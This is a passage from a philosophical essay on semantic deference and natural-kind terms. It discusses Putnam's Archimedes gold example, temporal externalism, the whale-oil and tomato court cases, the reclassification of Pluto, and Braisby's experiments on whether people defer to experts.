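Others favor operationalism because they dislike claims that nobody can check. If X was not gold, Archimedes seems to have said something false and could not, even in principle, have known it. Putnam thought this was inaccurate, because in many situations X would have behaved unlike the other things Archimedes called gold. It might have separated into two metals when melted, conducted differently, or vaporized at a different temperature. He imagined modern visitors performing such experiments while Archimedes watched.

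The demonstration has two stages:

1. Archimedes sees that X behaves differently in several respects from his other samples. He learns no modern theory, but he can check the results for himself. Putnam thought he would eventually conclude that X might not be gold.
2. The visitors tell him that gold has a certain structure, that X has a different one, and that this is why X behaved differently. Putnam thought he would then undoubtedly agree that X was not gold.

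The first stage shows that Archimedes could have observed the difference between X and gold by comparing X with samples he had chosen himself, even if he needed someone else's furnace. The difference therefore does not exist only from the standpoint of modern chemistry. This makes the comparison with Neanderthal theory much less persuasive, because Archimedes would have had a reason to doubt his verdict before anyone asked him to accept a new theory.

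The first stage does not establish that X was not gold, as Putnam acknowledged. Archimedes might have thought that a piece of gold could behave strangely for some other reason, or that there were two kinds of gold, just as there are two minerals that people call jade. Putnam relied on the second stage, where the visitors bring in modern theory, to exclude these possibilities.

He also thought the demand for a check was misguided. If there are infinitely many binary stars, then it is true that there are, even though this may be impossible to verify.

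The demonstration assumes that Archimedes took being gold to require more than having the familiar properties. He might instead have watched every experiment and replied that X was still gold because it had those properties. In that case his word would have covered X and differed in meaning from the modern chemist's. Putnam admitted that we cannot be certain that Greek words for natural kinds worked like English ones, but he thought there could be no serious doubt about the English words. His argument is therefore more secure for the metallurgists of 1800, say, than for Archimedes.

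The little evidence we have about ancient speakers does not all favor Putnam. *Externalism without Essentialism* cites the historian G. E. R. Lloyd on experiments that Aristotle reported. Heating wine and catching the vapor on a metal lid produced a colorless, tasteless liquid with a little alcohol in it. Aristotle called this water, as he did the liquid from heated seawater. Lloyd thinks we should not accuse him of an error, because that would attribute to him a modern notion of chemically pure substances.

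Lloyd's example shows that Aristotle tolerated impurities that a chemist would not, but nobody can now find out how he would have responded if someone had shown him that the liquid from the wine was harder to freeze. If he had said that this made no difference, his word for water probably did cover both liquids. If he had taken back what he said, he would have been treating the word as Putnam expected.

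The way people react to correction gives Putnam some support. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* points out that Burge's patient, once the doctor has corrected him, thinks he used to have a false belief about arthritis, not that he used to mean something else by the word. Archimedes might well have said the same about X. An operationalist would then have to tell him that his earlier statement was true and that his word had since changed its meaning without his noticing. People can be wrong about what they used to mean, but it is hard to see what would have misled Archimedes, since he would have forgotten nothing and only learned more about the metal.

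### Four things to defer to

If Archimedes would have accepted correction about X, one can ask what he would have been deferring to. There are at least four possibilities:

- **Present experts.** X is gold if the best judges of his own day say it is.
- **Later experts.** X is gold if the metallurgists of some later period say it is.
- **Fully informed experts.** X is gold if people who knew everything relevant about it would say it is, whether or not such people ever exist.
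- **The nature of the samples.** X is gold if it has the nature that the standard samples of gold share, whatever anyone says.

Deferring to the experts of the time leads to the operationalist's verdict that X was gold because Greek goldsmiths would have accepted it as gold. No discovery about the metal could then show that they were all wrong.

Deferring to later experts leads to Putnam's verdict, but only because metallurgy happened to improve. If people had forgotten how to test metals, later experts would have known less than Archimedes did, and it would be strange to let them decide what he had meant. It is also unclear which later experts should count, those of 1975 or those of 2300. Later experts deserve attention because they usually know more, and this is a reason to prefer fully informed experts to whoever comes next. But fully informed experts would be right about X only because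 they knew what X was like, so deferring to them mostly amounts to deferring to the nature of the samples.

De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, accept something close to this. They distinguish two ways of relying on experts for the meaning of a word. With "arthritis", they think, speakers defer to medical experts' definition. With "water", speakers defer to the nature of the stuff, and experts matter because they have the best available knowledge of it. That knowledge does not become the definition of the word. The experts only track what people originally pointed to and study it as accurately as they can.

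De Brabanter and Leclercq acknowledge that it is awkward to speak of deferring to the world, because the world cannot correct anyone. They propose that speakers defer to the world by deferring provisionally to people. A speaker defers to present experts, but more to better-informed future experts, and fundamentally to the "ultimate experts" who would have the last word. They connect this idea with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In a conference talk, De Brabanter and Leclercq (2022) called deference to a thing's true nature "ultimate" and deference to the people likeliest to capture that nature "proximal".

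This explains how Archimedes could have trusted the goldsmiths of his day and still been willing to overrule them after the demonstration. But the ultimate experts are not a perfect substitute for nature. Some facts about metals may leave no trace that anyone could ever find, as with Putnam's binary stars, and even the ultimate experts could be wrong about those facts.

On this account, much also depends on the speaker. De Brabanter and Leclercq think that one person may defer to the community's usage for "game", which has no expert definition, and to science for "water", and that two people may treat the same word differently. If so, whether Archimedes was wrong about X depends on how he treated the word *chrysos*, and Putnam could not verify his assumption about that.

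### Which nature?

The main objection to deferring to the nature of the samples is that the samples in any set are alike in many ways, and nature does not determine which similarities matter. Kripke could answer that every kind has an essence, but Putnam held that a property's importance depends on people's interests. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam was therefore no longer entitled to assume a single sameness relation.

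The following examples concern water and come mostly from the philosopher of physics Erik Curiel. In the Navier–Stokes theory of how fluids move, two fluids are the same if they match in certain quantities, so liquid water is a different substance from ice or steam. In elementary chemistry, all three are the same substance because of what they are made of. The Standard Model, the theory of fundamental particles, seems unable to single out water at all. Someone who asks whether a sample is "the same substance" as water could therefore be asking any of several questions with different answers. Putnam wrote in 1990 that his argument needed "a notion of substance-identity, not a series of notions", but these sciences provide a series.

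It is difficult to describe an intention of the speaker's that would determine the right relation. If ancient speakers intended only to describe the world as it really is, Putnam's view would be no different from Kripke's. Nobody before modern chemistry could have intended to classify things as modern chemists do. *Externalism without Essentialism* suggests on Putnam's behalf that ancient speakers intended to explain how things behave by what they are made of. An ancient Greek could have intended that, but things have parts at many scales, and the intention doesn't specify that molecules are the relevant parts. The paper concludes that without essences, externalism cannot guarantee that scientists keep referring to the same things when their theories change. Putnam adopted externalism mainly to secure that guarantee.

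The same paper makes a related objection to Twin Earth that does not affect the case of X. Physicists can calculate many of water's observable properties from its molecular structure. If a liquid with a different composition shared all those properties, modern chemistry would be badly wrong, and we would lose our reason for thinking that composition matters so much. Perhaps nobody would know what to call the liquid. X behaves differently from gold because its structure is different, and connections like this give people a reason to care about structure.

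Even so, whether X is gold may depend on people's interests. If X separates into two metals when melted because it is gold mixed with copper, it is like a nine-carat ring, which an assay office accepts as gold but a chemist may not. If X contains no gold at all, it is hard to think of any science or trade that would class it with the standard samples. Putnam's verdict that X is not gold is therefore safe if X contains no gold, but doubtful if X is a mixture like the ring. The doubtful case does not support operationalism, because a word's extension can be partly open without the word meaning whatever passes the tests available at the time.

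Experts who knew every property of the metal could still disagree about which properties make something gold, so consulting them would not help with the doubtful versions.

### Letting later usage decide

If the samples leave more than one sameness relation open, later use of the word might determine which was the right one. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, defends this view, called temporal externalism, on which what a speaker means can depend partly on how people use the word after she has spoken. Jackman describes the division of labor across time, which Putnam had only mentioned, as people's confidence that somebody once knew or someday will know exactly what a word applies to, even if nobody knows now.

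His first example, adapted from the philosopher Mark Wilson, is about an isolated island where birds are the only things that fly. The islanders have a word, "ave", and believe that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. One of them, Edwin, sees an airplane in the sky and calls it an ave. When it lands, he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he had first seen the airplane on the ground, he would have decided it was not an ave, and when it took off he would have concluded that other things can fly too. In either case he would think that he had meant the same thing by "ave" all along.

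Jackman also gives the real example of "Grant's zebra", a name naturalists introduced around 1820 for a type of zebra in Kenya. A few years later they named a different-looking type in what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They then discovered that the two types interbreed near the Zambezi river and gradually shade into each other, and that both are races of one species. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. The zebras in Kenya have striped feet, but those in Zimbabwe do not. So on Jackman's view, someone who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet said something true, but would have said something false if the naturalists had taken a different route.

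Jackman counts a later change in usage only if earlier usage had left it open, meaning that the new usage preserves enough of what people already believed and said, and that no alternative preserves significantly more. "Girl" once applied to boys as well, but the later change does not make everyone who called a boy a girl mistaken, because the word has changed its meaning. Jackman's later paper *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* adds that changes count only if they have an epistemic motive, not if people make them for practical reasons.

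He suggests that usage may already have settled the meaning of "gold" by 1750. If Greek usage in Archimedes' time still left open whether X was gold, then later metallurgists helped to settle what Archimedes had meant. Putnam thinks they only discovered that Archimedes had been wrong.

Most people find it hard to believe that what someone meant in 1820 could depend on where other naturalists went in 1823. Jackman answers that such dependence does not require the future to cause anything in the past. If someone said in 1995 that Bill Clinton would win re-election, the election of 1996 made the statement true without causing anything in 1995. The comparison is limited, because everyone in 1995 knew what the statement claimed, whereas Jackman thinks later events can help determine which claim a speaker made.

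The case can also be explained without appealing to future usage. The philosopher Hartry Field held that a word can refer partly to one thing and partly to another. On this view, "Grant's zebra" in 1820 referred partly to the Kenyan race and partly to the whole species. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither, so the remark about striped feet was neither true nor false. Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer his own account, but he thinks that anyone who lets past usage and other people's usage affect what a speaker means has little reason to exclude future usage. One reason to exclude it might be that a diligent inquirer in 1820 could have studied past and present usage, but not usage that didn't exist yet.

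*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* makes a different objection. Edwin can think that his understanding of "ave" never changed only if he had a stable underlying belief about aves, and that belief would have to allow for events he could not have foreseen. In *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019), Jussi Haukioja argues that temporal externalism can be true of some natural kind terms. He requires only that speakers be disposed to reassess their use of a word when they learn how people later use it. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* replies that such a disposition must rest on a belief of the same kind. This reply is not very convincing, because the paper allows that someone in 1750 could believe that water was whatever filled the lakes without knowing what that was, and a speaker can likewise be ready to follow later usage without knowing what it will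 be.

It is less clear that speakers have the disposition Haukioja describes. In Putnam's demonstration, Archimedes changes his mind because of what he sees X do. Suppose the visitors had performed no experiments and only told him that people two thousand years later would not call X gold. He might have suspected that these people knew something about X that he did not, but he could reasonably have asked what it was before withdrawing his claim.

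## When groups of experts classify differently

Archimedes and his modern visitors could have settled most of their disagreement about the metal X by learning more about it, but some disputes about kinds continue even when everyone agrees on the facts. American courts resolved two of them in the nineteenth century, one about whales and one about tomatoes, and astronomers voted on another, about Pluto, in 2006. In each case, more than one group had some claim to say what the word covered.

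### Whale oil

In 1818, a New York law meant to protect the public from contaminated oil required inspectors to measure, check and brand all fish oil on sale in the state. An inspector could demand $25 for each barrel that had not been inspected. Samuel Judd bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil, and an inspector named James Maurice sued him for the penalty. Judd answered that whale oil was not fish oil. The case came before the Mayor's Court in New York City at the end of December, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*.

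Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly took "fish oil" to include whale oil, and they cited scripture in support. Judd's side relied on science. Their witness Samuel Mitchill, a former senator and a professor of natural history and chemistry at Columbia, testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man" and that only politicians and lawyers still said otherwise. The jury found for Maurice in 15 minutes. Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018) quotes a humorous report from the time that puts the whalers on the winning side and "the modern literati" on the losing one. If the report is accurate, some of the people with the most practical experience of whales disagreed with the naturalist.

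Judd asked for a new trial. The judge knew the legislature was considering a new bill, so he waited. The new act limited inspection to fish liver oil, which he took as implicitly confirming that the old law had covered whale oil. He refused the request, and Maurice soon resigned because his job was no longer worth much.

The verdict settled what Judd owed but not how people would talk about whales. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* (1851) still insisted that a whale was a fish, although he knew what the naturalists thought. English speakers eventually sided with Mitchill, and most now learn as children that whales are mammals and not fish.

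The jury may still have been right. The jurors had to decide what "fish oil" meant in an inspection law, and they could accept everything Mitchill knew about whale anatomy and still find for Maurice. A whale's lungs have no obvious bearing on whether a barrel of its oil is contaminated. An oil merchant probably knew more about contamination than a naturalist did.

### Tomatoes

The tariff of 1883 imposed a duty of ten percent on imported vegetables and let fruit in free. When importers named Nix brought tomatoes from the West Indies to New York in 1886, the customs collector, Edward Hedden, charged them the vegetable duty. They paid under protest and sued to get their money back.

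Neither side called a botanist. The lawyers read dictionary definitions aloud, and Hedden's side included those of "pea", "cucumber" and "squash". The importers called two men who had sold fruit and vegetables for 30 years, and both testified that the words had no special meaning in the trade. One added that traders used "fruit" only for plants or parts of plants that contain seeds. He did not say that everything with seeds was a fruit, which would have helped the importers.

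In 1889 Lacombe, the trial judge in *Nix v. Hedden*, explained that if the words of a tariff have neither a special commercial sense nor a scientific meaning that differs from their common one, they are words of common speech, and it is the judge's job to interpret them. He directed the jury to find for Hedden, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1893.

In his opinion, which FindLaw reprints, Justice Horace Gray conceded that a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But he said that "in the common language of the people" they are all vegetables, because people grow them in kitchen gardens and eat them with the main part of dinner, whereas they generally eat fruit for dessert. Gray used dictionaries only as aids to memory, because he thought the court already knew the ordinary meaning of English words. He was therefore claiming the authority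 of a competent speaker and a judge's power to decide the case. A survey of cooks might have shown that he was wrong about how people talked, but a botanist's study of tomatoes could not have.

Ordinary speakers did not have to change how they classified tomatoes. Smithsonian Magazine's *Tomatoes Have Legally Been Vegetables Since 1893* describes the tomato as technically a fruit, then classifies it by whether people eat it for dinner or for dessert. Burge's patient withdrew his claim to have arthritis in his thigh when the doctor corrected him, but a cook who hears that tomatoes are fruit will usually agree and still keep them in the vegetable drawer, because she never meant to say anything about how the plant reproduces.

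### Planets

Astronomers began to argue about the word "planet" because they had found more objects like Pluto. In the 1990s they discovered icy bodies beyond Neptune in orbits similar to Pluto's, and in 2005 Eris, which has about a third more mass than Pluto (Pearson, 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*). If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to explain why Eris was not.

The International Astronomical Union (IAU), the professional body that names objects in space, took up the question at its assembly in Prague in August 2006. The draft of 16 August would have kept Pluto and added Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's largest moon, as Schilling, in *Planets and Dwarf Planets*, reported. After a week of argument, the members instead adopted a definition on which a planet in our solar system is a body that:

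- orbits the Sun;
- has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round;
- has cleared the neighborhood around its orbit.

Pluto meets the first two conditions but not the third, because it shares its region with many other bodies. The members classed it as a "dwarf planet" by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions, at an assembly that more than 2,500 astronomers had attended. They also rejected a proposal to call the other eight "classical planets", which would have allowed dwarf planets to count as another kind of planet. Schilling writes that the majority explicitly intended dwarf planets not to count as planets.

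The astronomers' claim to authority rested partly on their knowledge and partly on procedure. In a release before the vote, the IAU quoted its president on the "open democratic process" behind its resolutions. The IAU (2006) described the definition as one for its own usage, but schools and textbooks largely adopted it, and most people now learn that there are eight planets.

Many planetary scientists did not accept the IAU's definition. *Moons Are Planets* (2021) argues that since about 1960 they have used a geophysical concept of a planet, based on what a body is like rather than where it orbits, and that they apply it to moons as well. According to the paper, scientists had also counted moons as planets from the Copernican revolution until the 1920s. Astronomers then adopted a folk classification, which the IAU used as the basis for its definition. If this history is right, the experts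 had deferred to the public about what counts as a planet.

The dispute became political in April 2026, when NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he wanted Pluto to be a planet again. BGR's *NASA Chief Jared Isaacman Is Fighting To Make Pluto A Planet Again* reports that he wanted Clyde Tombaugh, the American who discovered Pluto, to get the credit he deserved. Tombaugh's credit may be a reason to want the label back, but it is not evidence about Pluto. BGR also cites a 2025 study according to which a geological definition would raise the number of planets from eight to 150.

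### Discovering a boundary and choosing one

The astronomers' vote does not by itself show that they were making a choice, since a panel of doctors can vote on whether a drug works without affecting whether it does. A more useful question is whether further information about the thing could settle the dispute. In 2015 the New Horizons spacecraft photographed mountains and glaciers on Pluto. The pictures encouraged those who want the decision reversed, according to Down To Earth's *20 years of being an outcast* (2026). But no photograph of Pluto could show whether a planet has to clear its orbit. Paul Byrne, a planetary scientist who thinks that Pluto and the other dwarf planets are planets, accepts that the debate is partly about words. "Nature doesn't care what we call Pluto," he told Cooper (2026), in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*.

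In its resolution, the IAU also presented the definition as a choice, stating that recent discoveries had led its members "to create a new definition". Astronomers had discovered Eris and found that Pluto has many neighbors. A member who believed that Pluto had cleared its orbit would have been wrong however she voted. But the members chose to make clearing an orbit a condition of being a planet, and given that condition, it was a matter of fact that Pluto did not qualify.

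The whale case also involved both a discovery and a choice. Naturalists had found that whales resemble land mammals in their anatomy, but someone still had to decide whether such an animal could be called a fish. In the tomato case, the importers and the customs collector did not disagree about the facts, and even complete knowledge of tomatoes would not have settled what duty to charge.

Sometimes experts find a difference between kinds, but people keep using the same word for both. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that "jade" covered two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. *Externalism without Essentialism* quotes a standard Putnam used in 1990, by which two things are the same substance if and only if they obey the same natural laws. By that standard, nephrite and jadeite are different substances. Jewelers went on calling both minerals jade. They could have kept the word for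 nephrite alone, since the chemistry did not require either choice.

### Knowing the subject and having authority over the word

Mitchill knew more about whales than anyone on the jury, and a botanist would have known more about tomatoes than Gray did, but scientific expertise did not confer authority over a word in a statute. New York's legislature had used "fish oil" to say which barrels needed inspecting, and Congress had used "vegetables" to say which imports were subject to duty. Courts have the power to interpret such words, and legislatures can replace them. New York's legislature soon narrowed its law to liver oil, which it could do without taking a view on what whales are.

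An institution that settles how a word is used for one purpose has authority only over its use for that purpose. The Supreme Court could tell customs officers how to classify tomatoes, but a botanist who ignored the ruling in a textbook would not be making a mistake. Likewise, the IAU has good reason to want a fixed list of planets, since it has to arrange names for new objects and planned a separate naming process for bodies like Pluto, but a geologist comparing the surfaces of Pluto and Mars does not need that list.

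Putnam's gold factory makes it easy to confuse the two roles, because an assay office both measures the metal and stamps it. The assayer only discovers how much gold a ring contains, while the law sets the rule that a nine-carat ring qualifies for a hallmark. Lawmakers could change that rule without learning anything new about gold.

Knowledge of the subject still matters to people with authority over a word. If the New York legislature had wanted to stop a disease that spreads through the fat of mammals, a law about "fish oil" would have been badly drafted, and Mitchill would have been the right person to consult. An expert can tell lawmakers whether a category will serve their purpose, even if she has no special standing to choose that purpose.

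### Dupré, LaPorte and Putnam

The British philosopher John Dupré holds that everyday and scientific classifications cut across each other and that neither corrects the other. He calls his view promiscuous realism because it recognizes many real ways of dividing up living things and lets people's purposes determine which to use. *Externalism without Essentialism* explains that he rejects the principle that one thing can belong to two natural kinds only if one kind includes the other. His examples include onions and garlic, which botanists long placed in the lily family, although people don't call onions lilies.

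The tomato suits Dupré's view well. Botanists group it with grapes, and cooks group it with potatoes and lettuce. Early in his 1975 paper, Putnam mentioned borderline cases and suggested that a formal treatment of words like "tree" would need "fuzzy sets", to which things can belong to a degree. Degrees might help with a very tall shrub, but the tomato is a different kind of case, because botanists count it as entirely a fruit and cooks don't count it as one at all.

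The whale is a harder case for Dupré's view, since nearly everyone now thinks a child who calls a whale a fish needs correcting. He can answer that people changed how they use the word because schools taught them the zoologists' classification. He can add that zoology supports "whales are mammals" more directly than it supports "whales are not fish". Mammals form a single branch of the tree of life, but the animals we call fish do not, since a lungfish is more closely related to us than to a tuna. Even the modern use of "fish" therefore does not simply follow ancestry.

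The American philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that earlier speakers had often left such questions open and that scientists later settled them. In 1818, people applied "fish" to whales, but they also expected fish to have a good deal in common besides fins and a life in the water. Whales fitted only some of what people believed about fish. On LaPorte's account, scientists made a vague word more precise rather than discovering that whales had never been fish. They could have made the word precise in a way that included whales without breaking with earlier usage. Jackman would let the later decision determine what people had meant in 1818, but LaPorte's account does not require this and can leave the earlier sentence without a definite truth value.

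The trial gives LaPorte some support, because competent English speakers who knew a lot about whales were on both sides, but it is not conclusive, since competent speakers can also disagree when one side is wrong. Pluto is a harder case for him because textbooks had listed it as a planet for some 75 years, so it is difficult to say that usage had left the matter open. The astronomers seem instead to have changed what the word "planet" applied to.

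Putnam's position is between these. He thought that which properties matter depends on people's interests, so on his account the answer about Pluto is different for someone who studies how orbits develop than for someone who studies mountains and ice. *Externalism without Essentialism* notes that he cited Dupré's view of biological kinds with approval. But Putnam also believed that later scientists often describe the same things better than earlier ones did, and this is harder to maintain if every change of interest can change the kind.

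A realist can reply that some classifications are better supported than others, whatever anyone's interests are. If we learn that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal, we can predict that it is warm-blooded and feeds its young on milk, but if we learn only that it is a fish in the 1818 sense, we can predict little beyond its shape and where it lives. "Objects discovered by Americans" would be a poor category for astronomy even if Isaacman preferred it, because we could infer nothing else about Pluto from its membership.

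Both sides in the planet dispute make arguments of this realist kind. *Moons Are Planets* claims that the geophysical concept gives more scientific insight than the IAU's. David Grinspoon of the Planetary Science Institute, whom BGR quotes, wants the definition to depend on a body's intrinsic properties. He points out that the early Earth also shared its orbit with many small objects for hundreds of millions of years. Defenders of the IAU can answer that, unlike Pluto, each of the eight planets now far outweighs everything else near its orbit, and that this difference is real and affected how the solar system developed.

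The realist reply succeeds against the idea that any classification is as good as any other. It gives scientists good reason to group whales with mammals. But it does not settle the choice between two definitions of "planet" that each support useful generalizations, and it has little relevance to a tariff, which is not designed for making predictions.

### Deferring to a decision

Someone who knows little astronomy should believe what astronomers report about Pluto's size, shape and neighbors. She does not have the same reason to believe that Pluto is not a planet, because people who know these facts best still disagree about whether it is one. Their disagreement is partly about what to count as a planet, so epistemic deference does not settle the question for her.

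She may have other reasons to follow the IAU. Using its definition makes her easier to understand, and she may be taking part in an activity that the IAU has authority over, such as naming a newly discovered object. She may also think that astronomers are better than she is at judging which categories will be useful in astronomy. If she follows the IAU for this last reason, she is deferring epistemically, but to the experts' judgment about categories rather than about Pluto. This reason is weaker when the experts are divided.

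More strangely, semantic deference can let a vote by experts change whether other people's sentences are true. In 2006 astronomers held the kind of vote that McKinsey had imagined for rheumatologists, although they narrowed their word instead of widening it. Suppose that someone who meant by "planet" whatever astronomers meant believed on 23 August that Pluto was a planet. If her word followed the vote, the sentence "Pluto is a planet" was false when she used it the next evening, although nobody had learned anything new about Pluto that day. Unlike Archimedes, who would have had to admit a mistake once he had seen the experiments on X, she had made no mistake, because her belief was correct by the standard astronomers were using at the time.

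She would also have to know which astronomers she was deferring to. If she has picked up "planet" from both the IAU and planetary scientists without noticing that they differ, she is like Moldovan's speaker who learned "liberal" from Americans and Europeans. Her word clearly applies to Jupiter and not to a comet, but there may be no answer to whether it applies to Pluto until she decides what she wants to use the word for. In the meantime, she can say that Pluto is round, orbits the Sun and has not cleared its orbit, since both groups accept this.

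## Whether people in fact defer: the experiments

Putnam guessed how Archimedes would have responded to experiments on the metal X, and Burge stipulated that his patient accepted the doctor's correction. Psychologists and philosophers have since put similar cases to ordinary people, mostly about food, household chemicals and the liquid on Twin Earth. The results matter much more to some theories than to others.

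### What the theories predict

Putnam's claim that the state of the community fixes a word's extension predicts very little about how people will answer experimenters' questions. On his account, a man who ignores every biologist can still mean salmon by "salmon", and is wrong whenever he applies the word to a trout. Cappelen and Deutsch's pure externalism is equally compatible with speakers deferring to experts or refusing to, so an experiment in which nobody deferred would refute neither view.

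Views that give the speaker's own attitude a role are easier to test. Someone who means by "salmon" whatever biologists mean by it should accept their verdict on whether an odd fish is a salmon, even if she already knows everything about the fish that they do. If she defers to the nature of the standard samples, she should accept the verdict only if she thinks the biologists are right about that nature. If she defers to the linguistic community, she should care more about what people in general call the fish. If she defers only about facts, she should follow the biologists whenever they seem to know something she doesn't. In most of the experiments the experts seem to know more than the participants, so people with different attitudes would give the same answers.

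The psychologists were mainly interested in another theory, psychological essentialism, which holds that people believe, rightly or wrongly, that the members of a kind share a hidden essence that makes them what they are. Braisby (2001), in *Deference in Categorisation*, reasoned that people who believe this should let scientists decide doubtful cases, because scientists know most about genes and chemical structure. He took this to be what Putnam's division of linguistic labor implies for concepts, but the deference he predicted is epistemic, since people would follow scientists because of what they know. He later acknowledged that the prediction depends on several beliefs, including that experts are generally reliable. People who do not defer may lack any one of these beliefs.

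### Oaks, maples and boats

In 1990 the American psychologist Barbara Malt described to participants objects that looked halfway between two categories, such as a tree halfway between an oak and a maple. Participants could choose to ask an expert, call the object whichever they wanted, or say they could tell which it was with more time. For natural kinds, 75 percent chose to ask an expert. For artifacts, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63 percent chose to call it whichever they wanted.

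People apparently think there is something to find out about the tree but not much about the boat. This fits the earlier description of kind terms, but it is weak evidence of deference. Braisby (2003) pointed out in *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds* that someone can ask an expert and then reject the answer. And like the buyer who takes her ring to an assayer, Malt's participants may want to know which kind of tree it is without letting the botanist decide what "oak" means.

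### Modified apples and salmon

Braisby's 2001 experiments tested whether people accept experts' answers. He began by finding cases that people were unsure about. Sixty-eight psychology students at the Open University in Britain imagined buying an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken and learning from the packaging that it was genetically modified. It looked, felt, smelled and tasted normal.

When the packaging said only that the food was modified, participants judged that it was still an apple, a salmon and so on in 96 percent of responses. This fell to 57 percent when about half the genetic material came from the same broader group, such as other fish for the salmon, and to 52.5 percent when half came from outside the group. Even when nearly all of it came from outside the group, the figure was 47.5 percent. Participants may have given much weight to appearance and taste, or they may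 not have known what to make of the genetic information. The story is also hard to believe, because an animal with almost no fish genes would not look and taste like a salmon.

Another 90 students read versions that added the opinion of "most biologists", and 62 more read the opinion of most shoppers. Each student saw every food twice, once with a positive verdict and once with a negative one.

| What the packaging revealed | Yes, with no verdict | Agreed with biologists' yes | Agreed with biologists' no | Agreed with shoppers' yes | Agreed with shoppers' no |
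|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified | 96% | 87.5% | 75.6% | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Half the genes from the same group | 57% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 71.3% | 55.0% |
| Half the genes from outside the group | 52.5% | 62.9% | 72.7% | 44.3% | 68.8% |

Not all of this agreement is deference. Nearly everyone already thought that a modified apple was an apple, so the 87.5 percent who agreed when biologists said it was did not have to give up their own view. The responses are much more informative when the biologists said no. Hardly anyone denied that the food was an apple or a salmon when there was no verdict, but about three quarters of responses denied it when the biologists did.

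The biologists had less influence when they said yes to food with half its genes from outside the group. More than a third of those responses disagreed with them. A student who defers to the nature of salmon has a reason to disagree, because she has just read that half of this fish's genes come from animals that are not fish. She may suspect that the biologists are using the word oddly.

Some students explained their answers in written comments. One would accept biologists' judgment that something was a fruit but not their judgment that it wasn't. Another wrote that biologists do not define the apple people eat, and that what counts is how it looks and tastes to everyone else. Like the cook who hears that tomatoes are fruit and keeps them with the vegetables, this student can accept everything biologists know about apples while denying that biologists have authority over how she uses the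 word.

These are percentages of responses, not of people. Braisby's paper on chemicals reports that about half of the participants in the earlier work switched to agree with experts and a quarter to agree with non-experts. A still later paper reports that 62 percent consistently deferred to the biologists.

### Water with a new formula

The 2003 experiments used vitamin C, salt, water and soap. In the water story, the manufacturer transforms the water chemically and has to give it a new formula, but it still looks, feels, smells and tastes like water. Giving it an unusual smell in another version made no significant difference. When participants were given no verdict, they accepted about two of the four products as the real thing.

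Braisby asked 30 other people to rate occupations for knowledge and trustworthiness on these subjects, to check whom people regarded as experts. Chemists were rated highest, at 5.7 out of 7, and shoppers were rated 2.3. A group of 60 students read chemists' verdicts and accepted an average of 3.0 of the four products when most chemists said yes, but only 0.4 when most said no. A separate group of 60 read shoppers' verdicts and accepted an average of 1.9 when most shoppers said yes and 1.1 when most said no.

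Half of the students in the first group followed the chemists in all eight scenarios. Six never changed their answers and one always contradicted the chemists. Most of the other 23 followed them in about half of the scenarios and ignored them in the rest. In the second group, nine students, or 15 percent, followed the shoppers every time. Braisby subtracted these 15 percent from the 50 percent who followed the chemists and concluded that only 35 percent consistently deferred because of the chemists' expertise.

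That conclusion is too strict in one way, because it counts a student as inconsistent if she followed the chemists about water, salt and vitamin C but not about soap. She may reasonably think that soap is whatever washes like soap. Braisby found that students differed in which substances they deferred about. This fits De Brabanter and Leclercq's view that two people can treat the same word differently, but students would also have differed if they had been guessing.

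The subtraction also assumes that people who follow shoppers have no good reason to. Braisby chose shoppers because they know little chemistry, and an essentialist has no reason to consult them about the structure of soap. But shoppers regularly use the word "soap". If most of them apply it to the new product, that is fairly direct evidence of how the community uses the word, and someone who defers to the community should take it into account. People who follow the shoppers may therefore be merely complying, or they may be deferring to the community.

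On Putnam's account, whether a liquid is water normally depends on its composition. Yet some students called the liquid water because chemists did, even though it had a new formula. We can't tell from their answers whether they assumed the chemists knew the change was trivial or let the chemists decide what "water" covers.

### Who defers

Braisby and Hanlon (2010), in *Categorisation, Deference and Cognitive Style*, repeated the simplest biological version with 20 undergraduates and 20 employed people from the neighborhood. Fifty-three percent followed the biologists in all eight scenarios, 35 percent never changed their answers, and 13 percent followed them in only some scenarios. The split between people who defer and people who don't therefore appeared again outside the Open University, though in a small sample.

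The participants also took a test in which they had to find a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. Psychologists call people who do badly at this "field-dependent", because the surroundings seem to influence what they see. In the field-dependent half, 89 percent consistently deferred to the biologists, compared with 23 percent in the other half. Braisby and Hanlon had expected this link because of an earlier study in which pairs of people estimated how fast a light was flickering. When field-dependent people heard that they were wrong and their partner was right, they shifted almost all the way to the partner's estimates.

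This makes compliance a more serious possibility. Finding hidden triangles in a puzzle has nothing to do with what "salmon" means, so if the puzzle predicts who will follow biologists, some participants may be following whatever opinion is in front of them. But the percentages imply groups of only 18 and 22 people, and psychologists disagree about whether the test measures social sensitivity or just spatial ability. The experiment also didn't test whether participants would follow shoppers, so it cannot show whether the same people would have followed anyone.

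When the biologists said that the food was not a salmon, participants mostly agreed, but more often than not they still called it a fish. This suggests that they accepted the specific claim without extending it to related categories, rather than simply giving in.

### Facts and recommendations

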